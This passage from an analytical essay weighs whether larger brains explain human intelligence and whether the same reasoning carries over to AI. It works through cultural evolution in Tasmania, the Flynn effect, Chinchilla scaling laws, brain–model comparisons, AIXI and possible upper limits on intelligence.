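Tasmania is the best-known test of the collective brain because its people may have lost skills as well as failing to gain new ones. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls their separation from the rest of humanity the longest on record. Archaeologists have found old bone tools on the island, but Tasmanians no longer made them when Europeans arrived.

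Henrich proposed an explanation in 2004. In his model, everyone in the younger generation tries to copy the most skilled older person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better by luck or talent, and a larger population has more of these lucky few. On average, the best person's skill changes in each generation by:

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

In this formula, α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much learners vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. This α is unrelated to Kremer's. Maintaining a skill takes about 620 learners if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 if the skill is harder to copy and α is nine times β. A population that shrinks from 5,000 to 2,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

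In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and the history. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one only required breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Afterwards, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. The lack of a boomerang doesn't show a loss either, because Tasmanians may never have had one.

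Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best expert available. If everyone copies only a parent, population size makes no difference in the model. A small group could also make up for having fewer gifted learners by practising more. However, Vaesen's earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), found that Henrich's model largely held up under more cautious assumptions. Henrich and eight co-authors answered the later critique in a letter, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016).

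Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, and only two supported an effect of population. One covered ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), covered 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts complex tools better than population density does.

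One reason for the difference may be that hunter-gatherers exchange ideas with neighbouring groups, so the size of one group is a poor measure of how many people its members learn from. Another may be that larger farming societies have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can spend years on one craft. In that case population size would still matter, but because of the division of labour rather than lucky copying.

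*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite of the expected effect in an experiment with paper planes. When participants could study one earlier plane, the planes flew further over successive generations. Those who could study two or four showed no improvement, perhaps because they had too much to remember. The task was short, whereas a real craftsman has years to compare designs, but the result suggests that access to more ideas helps only if people can use them.

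The Tasmanian evidence is therefore too weak to show that a shrinking population loses its skills. The broader claim that knowledge accumulates through many connected people doesn't depend on that evidence.

### Rising test scores

IQ scores provide more recent evidence that abilities can grow without a new kind of brain. In many industrialised countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Over a century, that rate would add 30 points, or two standard deviations, which happens to be the gain Shulman estimates from doubling brain size.

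Genes can't have changed enough in four generations to explain the rise in IQ scores. Better diets may have enlarged brains slightly, but the correlation between brain volume and IQ predicts a gain of less than 2 points from a 5 per cent increase in volume. Other likely causes include longer schooling, better health, smaller families and work that requires more abstract thinking. *Animal and human innovation* reports a broad claim by Muthukrishna and Henrich that social learning has driven both human IQ and inventiveness.

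The scores exaggerate the change in intelligence. Taken literally, they would mean that the average person a century ago had an IQ of about 70 by today's standards, low enough to make ordinary life difficult. Scores rose most on abstract puzzles and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic. People seem to have become better at particular ways of thinking that schools teach and the tests reward, rather than at everything. In some countries the scores have since stopped rising or fallen, so this source of improvement may be limited.

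### A brain that can absorb a culture

Accumulated culture explains why people today can do more than people 50,000 years ago, but not why chimpanzees have acquired so little of it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned some everyday tasks sooner than he did, but never learned to talk. Another couple raised a chimpanzee called Viki in the 1940s and, after years of training, got her to say about four words. Apes have trouble making the sounds of speech, so later researchers taught them symbols instead. The bonobo Kanzi learned several hundred, but no ape has acquired more than a small part of the culture around it.

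The apes tested by Herrmann and colleagues had also grown up in close contact with people, yet they solved only about one in ten of the problems that required learning by watching. Evidently, absorbing human culture requires a brain that differs from an ape's as well as access to that culture.

Henrich doesn't deny this. He thinks genes and culture evolved together, so that people became more willing to trust what others told them and better at choosing whom to copy. He disagrees with the idea that humans first became intelligent enough to invent technology and then invented it. On his account, the useful change was that we became better at learning from others, and much of what looks like individual intelligence is what we learned from them.

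A larger brain may still have mattered, because it can hold more of what it learns, but better social learning doesn't necessarily require one. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Thousands of years of living with people seem to have changed what dogs pay attention to. If a similar change helped make humans cultural, then part of the gain attributed to enlargement in premise 2 came from motivation and wiring.

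In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a related argument against expecting a sudden jump in AI. He points out that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, make technology or build up a culture. Fairly simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but selection didn't favor those changes because chimpanzees' survival depended on other things. Such abilities could improve very quickly once they became useful to our ancestors. Christiano thinks humans are better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but not overwhelmingly so.

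AI companies, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful for science and engineering. If an easy change could greatly improve these systems, somebody would probably have found an inferior version of it first. Christiano therefore expects AI to improve steadily, though perhaps very fast, and regards the jump from ape to human as weak evidence for a similar jump in machines.

This is a good reason not to base a forecast on the timing of human evolution. But it is less reassuring if developers spend years raising test scores while their systems still lack some ability that makes knowledge accumulate, such as learning permanently from each day's work. Adding that ability could then bring a sudden gain, even though developers had been aiming at useful machines.

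### What culture means for machines

Henrich's account has led people to opposite conclusions about AI. The online essay *Limits to Learning* argues that culture and data limit any single mind, human or artificial. It asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. The AI researcher François Chollet has made a similar case. On this view, new knowledge comes from trying things and mostly failing, so a brilliant machine would still need to collect observations before it could do anything unprecedented.

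The essay discusses an obvious counterexample, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed in days what people had learned about the game over centuries. It could do this because it generated unlimited data by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determined who had won. A machine can't use this method to learn how a new drug affects the human body. Mathematics is more like Go, since a computer can check a proof without doing an experiment. The limit therefore depends on the field, and is tightest where tests are slow or expensive.

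*Limits to Learning* understates the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees when it calls it "small to none". The Kelloggs' son and the chimpanzee Gua had the same home and teachers, but only he learned to talk. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, also draws on Henrich to argue that general intelligence has collective preconditions, and that making AI models larger isn't enough to produce it. But humans are the only example we have, so it is hard to tell what intelligence requires from what happened to be true of us.

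The opposite conclusion is also possible, because language models absorb much of our culture from text and don't have to repeat the 200,000 years people took to build it. Every copy of a model also starts with what the original had learned, and if one copy then learns something useful, its developers can train all the others on it. On this view, a shortage of observations is a reason to run many machines at once, each trying something different, and the limit on a single mind matters much less.

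Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect progress to come from groups of minds, and think the usual picture of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. In their history of intelligence, each great advance came from a new way of organising many minds: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the whole economy, but the system he worked in could manage it. They expect the next advance to involve billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), in a system that would grow more like a city than a single brain.

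Their evidence includes individual models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through hard problems by writing out something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. The researchers report that strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate, and that models became more conversational when training rewarded only correct answers. These results show that argument helps reasoning, but the whole debate takes place inside one model, so they could equally support the idea that a single machine can do the work of a group.

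Evans and colleagues also rely on the claim that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Most comparisons of primate brain size favour the opposite view, finding that diet predicts brain size better than group size does. Their case is stronger for the past few thousand years, when institutions changed a great deal without much change in brains.

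An intelligence explosion that involves many minds could still be fast, and one company could still control most of those minds. It is less clear whether a million AI agents would work well as a collective brain. Models can be copied without loss, which avoids the imperfect copying that Henrich thought had led Tasmanians to stop making bone tools. But copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a million of them may add less variety than a much smaller number of people who grew up in different places and learned different trades.

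## Does what size did for brains carry over to neural networks?

Premise 4 is easier to test than claims about our ancestors. An AI company can train hundreds of networks that differ only in size and length of training, while researchers can't vary the brain size of chimpanzees and give them all the same education. The experiments on networks show a regular benefit from scale, but they also show that size does little without more training. That is a problem for explanations that attribute human intelligence to a larger brain.

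### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures its prediction error, and is lower when the model gave more probability to the token that came next. A scaling law is an empirical formula for how the loss falls as the network's size, data and compute grow.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, produced the best-known one at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

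L = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, because language is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model couldn't reliably predict how "My sister's name is" ends. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited training data. The other letters are constants estimated from the data.

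The team then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data. The original constants are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated them as 1.8172, 482.01, 2085.43, 0.3478 and 0.3658. (Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

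| | Chinchilla, original constants | Tenfold, original constants | Chinchilla, 2024 constants | Tenfold, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.693 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.085 | 0.039 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data term | 0.142 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| **Loss** | **1.921** | **1.806** | **1.974** | **1.886** |

With the original constants, the loss falls by about 6 per cent, and the part of it above the floor falls by half. This takes a hundred times the compute, because training requires roughly 6 × N × D operations. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from about 14.6 to 16.4 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for a perfect model.

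With the 2024 constants, the loss falls by only 4.4 per cent. Besiroglu and colleagues took their data from a published chart, reading 240 of the original results off its coloured dots. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and a lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed it. With the original constants, the predicted loss for the larger model is below the floor in the new set, though the difference is within the margin of error.

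The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to the exact loss of a much larger model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the formula's main practical implication, that model size and data should increase at about the same rate, still holds after reanalysis. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, when fitted to small training runs, predicts large ones poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens.

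Size alone has a limited effect. By the original constants, a version of Chinchilla with unlimited parameters but the same text would have a loss only 0.085 lower, a smaller gain than from increasing both parameters and text tenfold. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used about the same compute, but it trained on only 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla beat it on most tests.

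### Lower loss and new abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the last digit of a sum. A model that learns to add will raise the probability it gives the right digit from 10 per cent to nearly 100, but its overall loss will fall by only 0.00023. It could get the same improvement by learning to spell some rare surnames. So we can't tell from a smooth fall in loss which abilities a model has gained.

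Hoffmann and colleagues' own results show that loss is only loosely connected to scores in particular subjects. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text in a standard set, including mathematics problems and scientific papers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 18 percentage points higher than Gopher in conceptual physics but only 2 points higher in electrical engineering. It did worse than Gopher in college mathematics (32 per cent against 37), formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. Luck may explain those four results, because the differences were small and neither model scored far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It is less likely to explain why the gains in other subjects varied so much.

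Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will complete the task 82 per cent of the time.

Shulman relies more on the record of sceptics' predictions than on the formula. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he says that sceptics have repeatedly named things neural networks could never do because of some fundamental limitation, and that scaling has kept proving them wrong. His examples include Winograd schemas, sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, and catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about barriers. It is weaker evidence that size removed the barriers, because developers also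 improved their designs over the same years, most importantly by inventing the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

### Brains and models compared

The table below takes its estimates of synapses, parameters and words from *Hostages* and adds a rough count of operations. For models, the count is 6 × N × D. For the brain, it assumes each synapse passes on one signal a second for 20 years and counts each signal as one operation.

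| | Human brain, first 20 years | Largest language models |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses or parameters | 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup>–10<sup>12</sup> |
| Words or tokens | 10<sup>8</sup>–10<sup>9</sup> | About 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Operations during learning | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>–6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>–6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

On these figures, the brain has far more connections than the models, but the models do 10 to 1,000 times as much calculation while they learn. Each row is only a loose comparison.

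A parameter is a number that stays fixed once training ends, whereas a synapse can change its strength for a few seconds or for years. But a synapse sometimes fails to pass on a signal, and it probably stores a much less precise value, so it could be equivalent to more or less than one parameter. The number of parameters also isn't a clear measure of a model, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The table overstates how much calculation those models do.

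A similar problem affects a well-known argument by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In 2014, he reasoned that neurons are so slow that anything a person can do in a tenth of a second must take only a few steps, so a ten-layer network should be able to do it too. This assumes that biological and artificial neurons are much alike, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* considers extremely doubtful. A real neuron may do a lot of processing in its branches before it fires. Still, networks did become very good at quick tasks such as recognising objects, which supports his conclusion even if the assumption is wrong.

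The count of operations depends on the same guess. If imitating one signal at a synapse takes 100 operations, the brain's total rises to between 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the same as the models'.

Counting words leaves out most of what a child experiences. If the eyes send the brain about ten million bits a second, a common estimate, a 20-year-old has received some 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits through them, more than 20 times the information in a model's training text. But people who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent, so the visual data can't be essential. And in language alone, somebody who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about a thousandth of the text a large model is trained on.

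It is unclear why people learn so much from so little. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives reasons to doubt two popular explanations: that children choose what to learn from, and that they have bodies to explore the world with. Children will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random. Training models on data from robots has not made the models better at other tasks.

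If the brain has a better method of learning, enlarging today's networks won't reproduce it. The networks may not need it, because they can make up for inefficient learning with more data, but the supply of human writing is limited. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain, would need 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, about 200 times as many as the largest models use now.

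### Are animals undertrained?

Shulman argues that natural selection leaves animals with far less training for their brain size than a company would give a neural network of similar size. He reasons that a company's costs rise roughly linearly with more training, while the disadvantage to an animal grows exponentially because it may die before it can use what it has learned.

His estimate that a human-sized brain would justify many millions of years of education is easy to reproduce. At 20 tokens per synapse, a brain with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would need 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. A child who took in ten token-sized pieces of experience every waking second would need almost 10 million years to reach that total.

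However, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from one type of network, and it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train some models on far more, because a small model is cheaper to run. A brain also takes a lot of energy to run, which makes it more puzzling that ours is so large for the training it gets. Evolution may have made up for the limited training, more likely by supplying a good way of learning than by training the brain in advance, since the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to set 10<sup>14</sup> synapses one by one. Shulman agrees that brains learn more efficiently than current models.

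Taken literally, the formula also counts against the argument from size. For a network with 10<sup>14</sup> parameters and 10<sup>9</sup> tokens of training, roughly the figures for a person, the parameter term is 0.007 and the data term is 1.12. Tripling the parameters to reach that size, about the step from an ape's brain to ours, would have lowered the loss by only 0.003. Doubling the experience would have lowered it by 0.2, about 60 times as much. So if brains followed the Chinchilla formula, enlarging them would have been almost useless, and longer childhoods and better teaching would explain nearly all of our ancestors' progress.

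Brains probably don't follow the formula, since they learn differently and these numbers are far outside the range of the experiments. If so, the formula also can't show that animals are undertrained. Shulman's point about costs doesn't depend on the formula, but it supports only the undisputed part of premise 4.

### Sutskever's steeper line

Sutskever has used brain size to argue for a change of method. Dastin (2024) reported in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* that he predicted the end of pretraining in a December 2024 speech. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Sutskever said that compute keeps growing, while we have "but one internet".

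He then showed a plot of brain mass against body mass. Most mammals lie near one line, but hominins (humans and our extinct relatives) follow a steeper one. According to the transcript in *Pre-Training Is Dead*, he called this an example of "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that he inferred AI might also need a new way to scale. Unlike Shulman, who uses the brain to argue for continuing the same kind of scaling, Sutskever uses it to argue that something else will have to be scaled up.

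He didn't say what that would be. The blog post *An observation on self-play* points to a clue in his 2017 talk, where he suggested that hominins became more intelligent by competing for position in the tribe. The equivalent in AI is self-play, the method behind AlphaGo Zero. Self-play would avoid the shortage of text, but it has worked mainly in games.

There is some evidence for the steeper line. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 1,400 living and extinct species and found 30 different lines. A species with ten times the body mass has about 3 times the brain mass on the original mammalian line, 1.7 times on the great ape line and about 12 times on the hominin line, which is the steepest. But the hominin line is based on only 11 species, and its slope of 1.10 could be anywhere from 0.74 to 1.46. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood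 flow rate to the brain increased faster* used 12 hominin species and got a slope of 0.76, close to the 0.71 for other monkeys and apes. More generally, *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* found that the relationship between brain and body mass is curved even on logarithmic axes, so the slope of a straight line depends on which animals it covers.

Hominin brains grew very large for their bodies, but the plot shows only size, not what an animal can do. Relative brain size can even rise because the body shrinks. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* reports that people today have relatively larger brains than early *Homo sapiens* did, because our bodies are smaller. Smaers and colleagues compare the polar bear with the California sea lion, which has a similar body mass but a brain half the size. The sea lion devotes a much larger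 share of its brain to regions associated with higher cognition, and it can learn new sounds. Nobody has tested polar bears well enough to say which animal is cleverer, but we can't work it out from brain and body mass alone.

The plot also doesn't show whether human brains scaled in a new way or just further in the old way. They have roughly the number of neurons expected of a primate brain that size, so a steeper line may mean only that our ancestors devoted more of their energy to their brains. The plot is therefore little evidence for Sutskever's view of the future of AI, though he may still be right.

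### Progress since 2025

Developers now improve models in three main ways. They can still pretrain a larger network on more text, the method the Chinchilla formula describes. They can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Or they can let a model reason for longer, writing out and checking intermediate steps before it answers.

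The last two methods help each other. CFG's *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* explains that a model gets more answers right when it thinks for longer, and those answers are better material for reinforcement learning. Companies rarely publish how much compute they spend on each method, so outsiders can't tell precisely how much each one contributed. However, some of the largest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. For example, scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems have risen rapidly. By the formula, a hundred times as much compute for pretraining would have lowered the loss by only a few per cent.

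That progress supports an argument from compute better than an argument from size. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both need many chips, but neither requires a larger network. They resemble practice and extra time to think, which can improve what people achieve without enlarging their brains. Such progress is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger brain made our ancestors more intelligent.

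Size still matters because reinforcement learning works by strengthening successes, so a model that never solves any problems has nothing to learn from. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will have about 100 successes to learn from after 100,000 attempts. *Pre-Training Is Dead* quotes a similar warning from the engineer Shital Shah that a weak model can use an enormous amount of compute on reasoning and still fail at a hard problem. A larger pretrained network may therefore be valuable mainly because it can begin to learn from practice when a smaller one could not.

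## Is human intelligence near an upper limit?

Premise 5, that nothing limits minds to the human level, has good support. Machines have advantages that no brain can match, the laws of physics allow intelligence well above ours, and mathematicians working with AI have recently solved problems that had gone unsolved for generations. But people already do some tasks about as well as anyone could, and nobody knows how much important work consists of such tasks.

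Natural selection favours whatever works better than the alternatives at the time, and it can only modify what already exists, so it doesn't produce the best possible design. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and have to leave through a gap in them, which gives each eye a blind spot. In an octopus's eye, the fibres lie behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. The brain probably contains similar compromises, in addition to harmful mutations and wiring that takes up space and energy.

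In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation, because our ancestors built one soon, by evolutionary standards, after they became able to. People had modern brains for perhaps 200,000 years before they began farming, which weakens the argument a little, but their brains didn't grow in that time.

By contrast, James Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that natural selection stopped rewarding extra intelligence once people could live in large groups held together by shared ideas, so no evolved species anywhere can become cleverer than we are. This is doubtful because, according to the cultural brain hypothesis, culture favors the evolution of larger brains. Even if he is right about evolution, engineers can keep improving a machine past the point where natural selection would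 have stopped.

### What machines have that brains lack

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and direct sharing of what each copy learns. They give few figures, so the table adds some common estimates.

| | Human brain | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|
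| Speed of basic steps | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A chip's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Reading | About 250 words a minute | Several books in seconds |
| Working memory | A handful of items | Hundreds of thousands of words |
| Size | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a building |
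| Copying | Impossible | Exact, including memories |
| Sharing skills | Speech, writing and practice | Copies can pool changes to their parameters |

The first two rows, where machines are millions of times faster, overstate how much faster they think. A chip does very little in each clock cycle, and a language model needs a vast number of operations to produce each word. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, which is about 30 times as fast as a person speaks.

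Signal speed matters more for how large a brain or machine can be. Even in the fastest nerve fibres, a signal takes just over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels 250 kilometres, so a machine that wide could have no more end-to-end delay than a brain. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that, in practice, moving data between chips can take longer than the calculations themselves.

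Copies of a model can learn together in a way that people can't. Each copy practises on different examples, and the developers average the resulting parameter changes, so every copy learns from the others' examples too. Learning from records of someone else's decisions is less reliable. Suppose doctors check for allergies before they prescribe penicillin, but the records show only the prescriptions. A model trained on those records learns that patients who get penicillin aren't allergic to it. When the model writes a prescription itself, it may treat its own decision as evidence that the drug is safe.

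Brains still use far less energy, but a company can buy more electricity, and all six of the advantages grow as computers improve.

### What physics and mathematics rule out

Any machine has to obey the laws of physics. A signal needs at least about 42 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, even on a straight path through it, so a mind spread around the planet couldn't react as a whole any faster than that. Physics also limits how much information fits into a given space and how fast matter can compute.

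The brain is far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. A perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase almost 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. A brain's synapses pass on perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. Even if imitating one signal took 1,000 erasures, the computer could imitate the synaptic signals of about 7,000 to 70,000 brains.

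According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a physical upper bound on intelligence as one reason to doubt that AI progress will run away. Some such bound must exist, but on these figures it is far above the brain.

Machines could stop improving long before they reach the limits set by physics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes several reasons. Even the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and even the best neural network may use its chip inefficiently. Training data may also lack the information needed for some skills. The physical limits therefore leave room for better minds, but they don't show that today's methods can produce them.

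Mathematics sets limits too. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a number of cities. There are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips through 20 cities and about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> through 30. Most computer scientists believe that no method can find the shortest trip quickly in every case, although nobody has proved it. Yet researchers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, because real cases have patterns that a good method can exploit. For most purposes, a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest would be good enough.

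Genewein and colleagues therefore think we can learn little from such results about whether a superintelligence could, for instance, cure ageing. We would need to know which problems are hard even to solve approximately, and theory is much less helpful there. The same limits apply to people, so they are no reason to expect machines to stop at our level.

### The best possible learner

A mind can learn from its data only what the data contain. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, to study how much a mind could learn from its data.

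AIXI begins with every computer program that might be producing what it observes. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so simpler explanations start with more weight. As observations come in, it drops the programs that predicted something else and reduces the weight of those that assigned the observations a low probability. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining programs by weight.

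A simple case shows how little data this method needs. Suppose the learner has to predict a series of yes-or-no answers, and the shortest program that gets them all right is 1,000 bits long. That program starts with a weight of 1/2<sup>1000</sup>, and the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. The learner always gives the answer with the most weight behind it, so each mistake rules out programs with at least half of the remaining weight. After 1,000 mistakes, at most 1/2<sup>1000</sup> would be left, and the correct program would account for all of it. The learner therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the series is.

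The number of mistakes depends on how complicated the world is. Nobody knows how long a program describing ours would have to be, so we can't calculate how close people come to the ideal. AIXI is also the best learner only on average over all the worlds a computer could simulate, and a specialised learner can do better in a particular world. For example, a newborn foal would walk sooner than AIXI because it inherits knowledge about legs and gravity that AIXI would have to learn.

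Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculation. Hutter also described a restricted version that considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each one t steps. Its computing time grows as t × 2<sup>l</sup>, so each extra bit doubles the work, and ten times as much compute allows programs only about three bits longer. A machine using this method would improve extremely slowly, however much hardware it had. To improve faster, it would need good shortcuts, and both evolution and engineers have found some.

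In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter doubts that people are already close to this ideal but can't rule it out. He sees no good argument that humans are near the top even among possible biological minds.

### Are people universal explainers?

In an interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that machines could never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. His first reason is that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. The hardware of minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory, and people could increase both with the same technology that machines use. His second reason concerns software. People can create explanations, and he thinks no explanation is permanently beyond us.

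The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch replies that people have long extended their minds with tools, and cites Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone.

Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory could be enormous. One reply in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* is that a truly universal computer has unlimited memory, whereas people don't, so some theories are too large for anyone to hold in mind. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician produced with AI in November 2026 fills 17 million lines of code. Somebody who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take 16 years to finish it, and would have forgotten most of it by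 then. Patel also doubts that people could easily increase their own speed and memory.

Patel also asks whether just anyone could have invented quantum computing, given that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. Deutsch thinks anyone could have, if they had wanted to and had absorbed the necessary culture. But if people who can't add up a bank deposit slip count as universal explainers, being one guarantees very little about what a mind will achieve.

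Deutsch's argument also leaves out how well a mind learns. Two computers can both be universal even if one runs a program that learns a language from a hundred million words and the other runs a program that needs ten trillion. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, apes fall short of us mainly because of their software, and there might be better software than ours. Deutsch would presumably reply that the ability to explain is all or nothing and that people already have it, but this is a conjecture, and we have only one species to test it on.

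### When the problem sets the limit

On some tasks, a better mind would make no difference. Hutter's example is noughts and crosses, which any attentive adult can play perfectly. The best human players have also come close to perfect play in draughts. Marion Tinsley, usually regarded as the greatest player, lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years. In 2007, a team of computer scientists proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

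Chess has a perfect strategy too, but the best human players were far from it. The highest human rating is 2,882, while the best programs have ratings of about 3,600 on lists that compare programs with one another. The two scales match only roughly, but if they matched exactly, a program with that rating would score about 60 points against the best human player for every point the human scored. Even these programs don't play perfectly, since perfect play would require searching an impossibly large number of positions.

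Other problems are hard because information is missing. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If errors double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely would extend a good forecast by less than a week, and no amount of intelligence would change that. Experiments also take time, so a mind that runs a thousand times faster gets a thousandth as much new information from the outside world per subjective hour of thinking.

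The real world sets limits of all these kinds. A drug trial may take a year no matter who designs it, but a better researcher might need 3 trials where an ordinary researcher needs 30. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* concludes that we don't know whether a shortage of very able workers is the main thing holding technology back. If it isn't, superintelligent machines might have less effect than people expect, but they would still be more intelligent than we are.

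### Above us on what scale?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. To turn this into one number, somebody has to decide how much each goal and environment counts, and equally reasonable formulas might give the same machine very different scores. People tend to choose tasks that people are good at, and few would include detecting electric fields in water.

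The Legg-Hutter score, which gives more weight to simpler tasks, has the same problem, because which tasks count as simple depends on the computer used to describe them. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of computer may matter in practice.

Even for a single ability, the size of an improvement depends on the units used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points. But every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds by ten, so the same progress looks exponential when measured in odds. Researchers could therefore agree that one machine is better than another but disagree about how much better.

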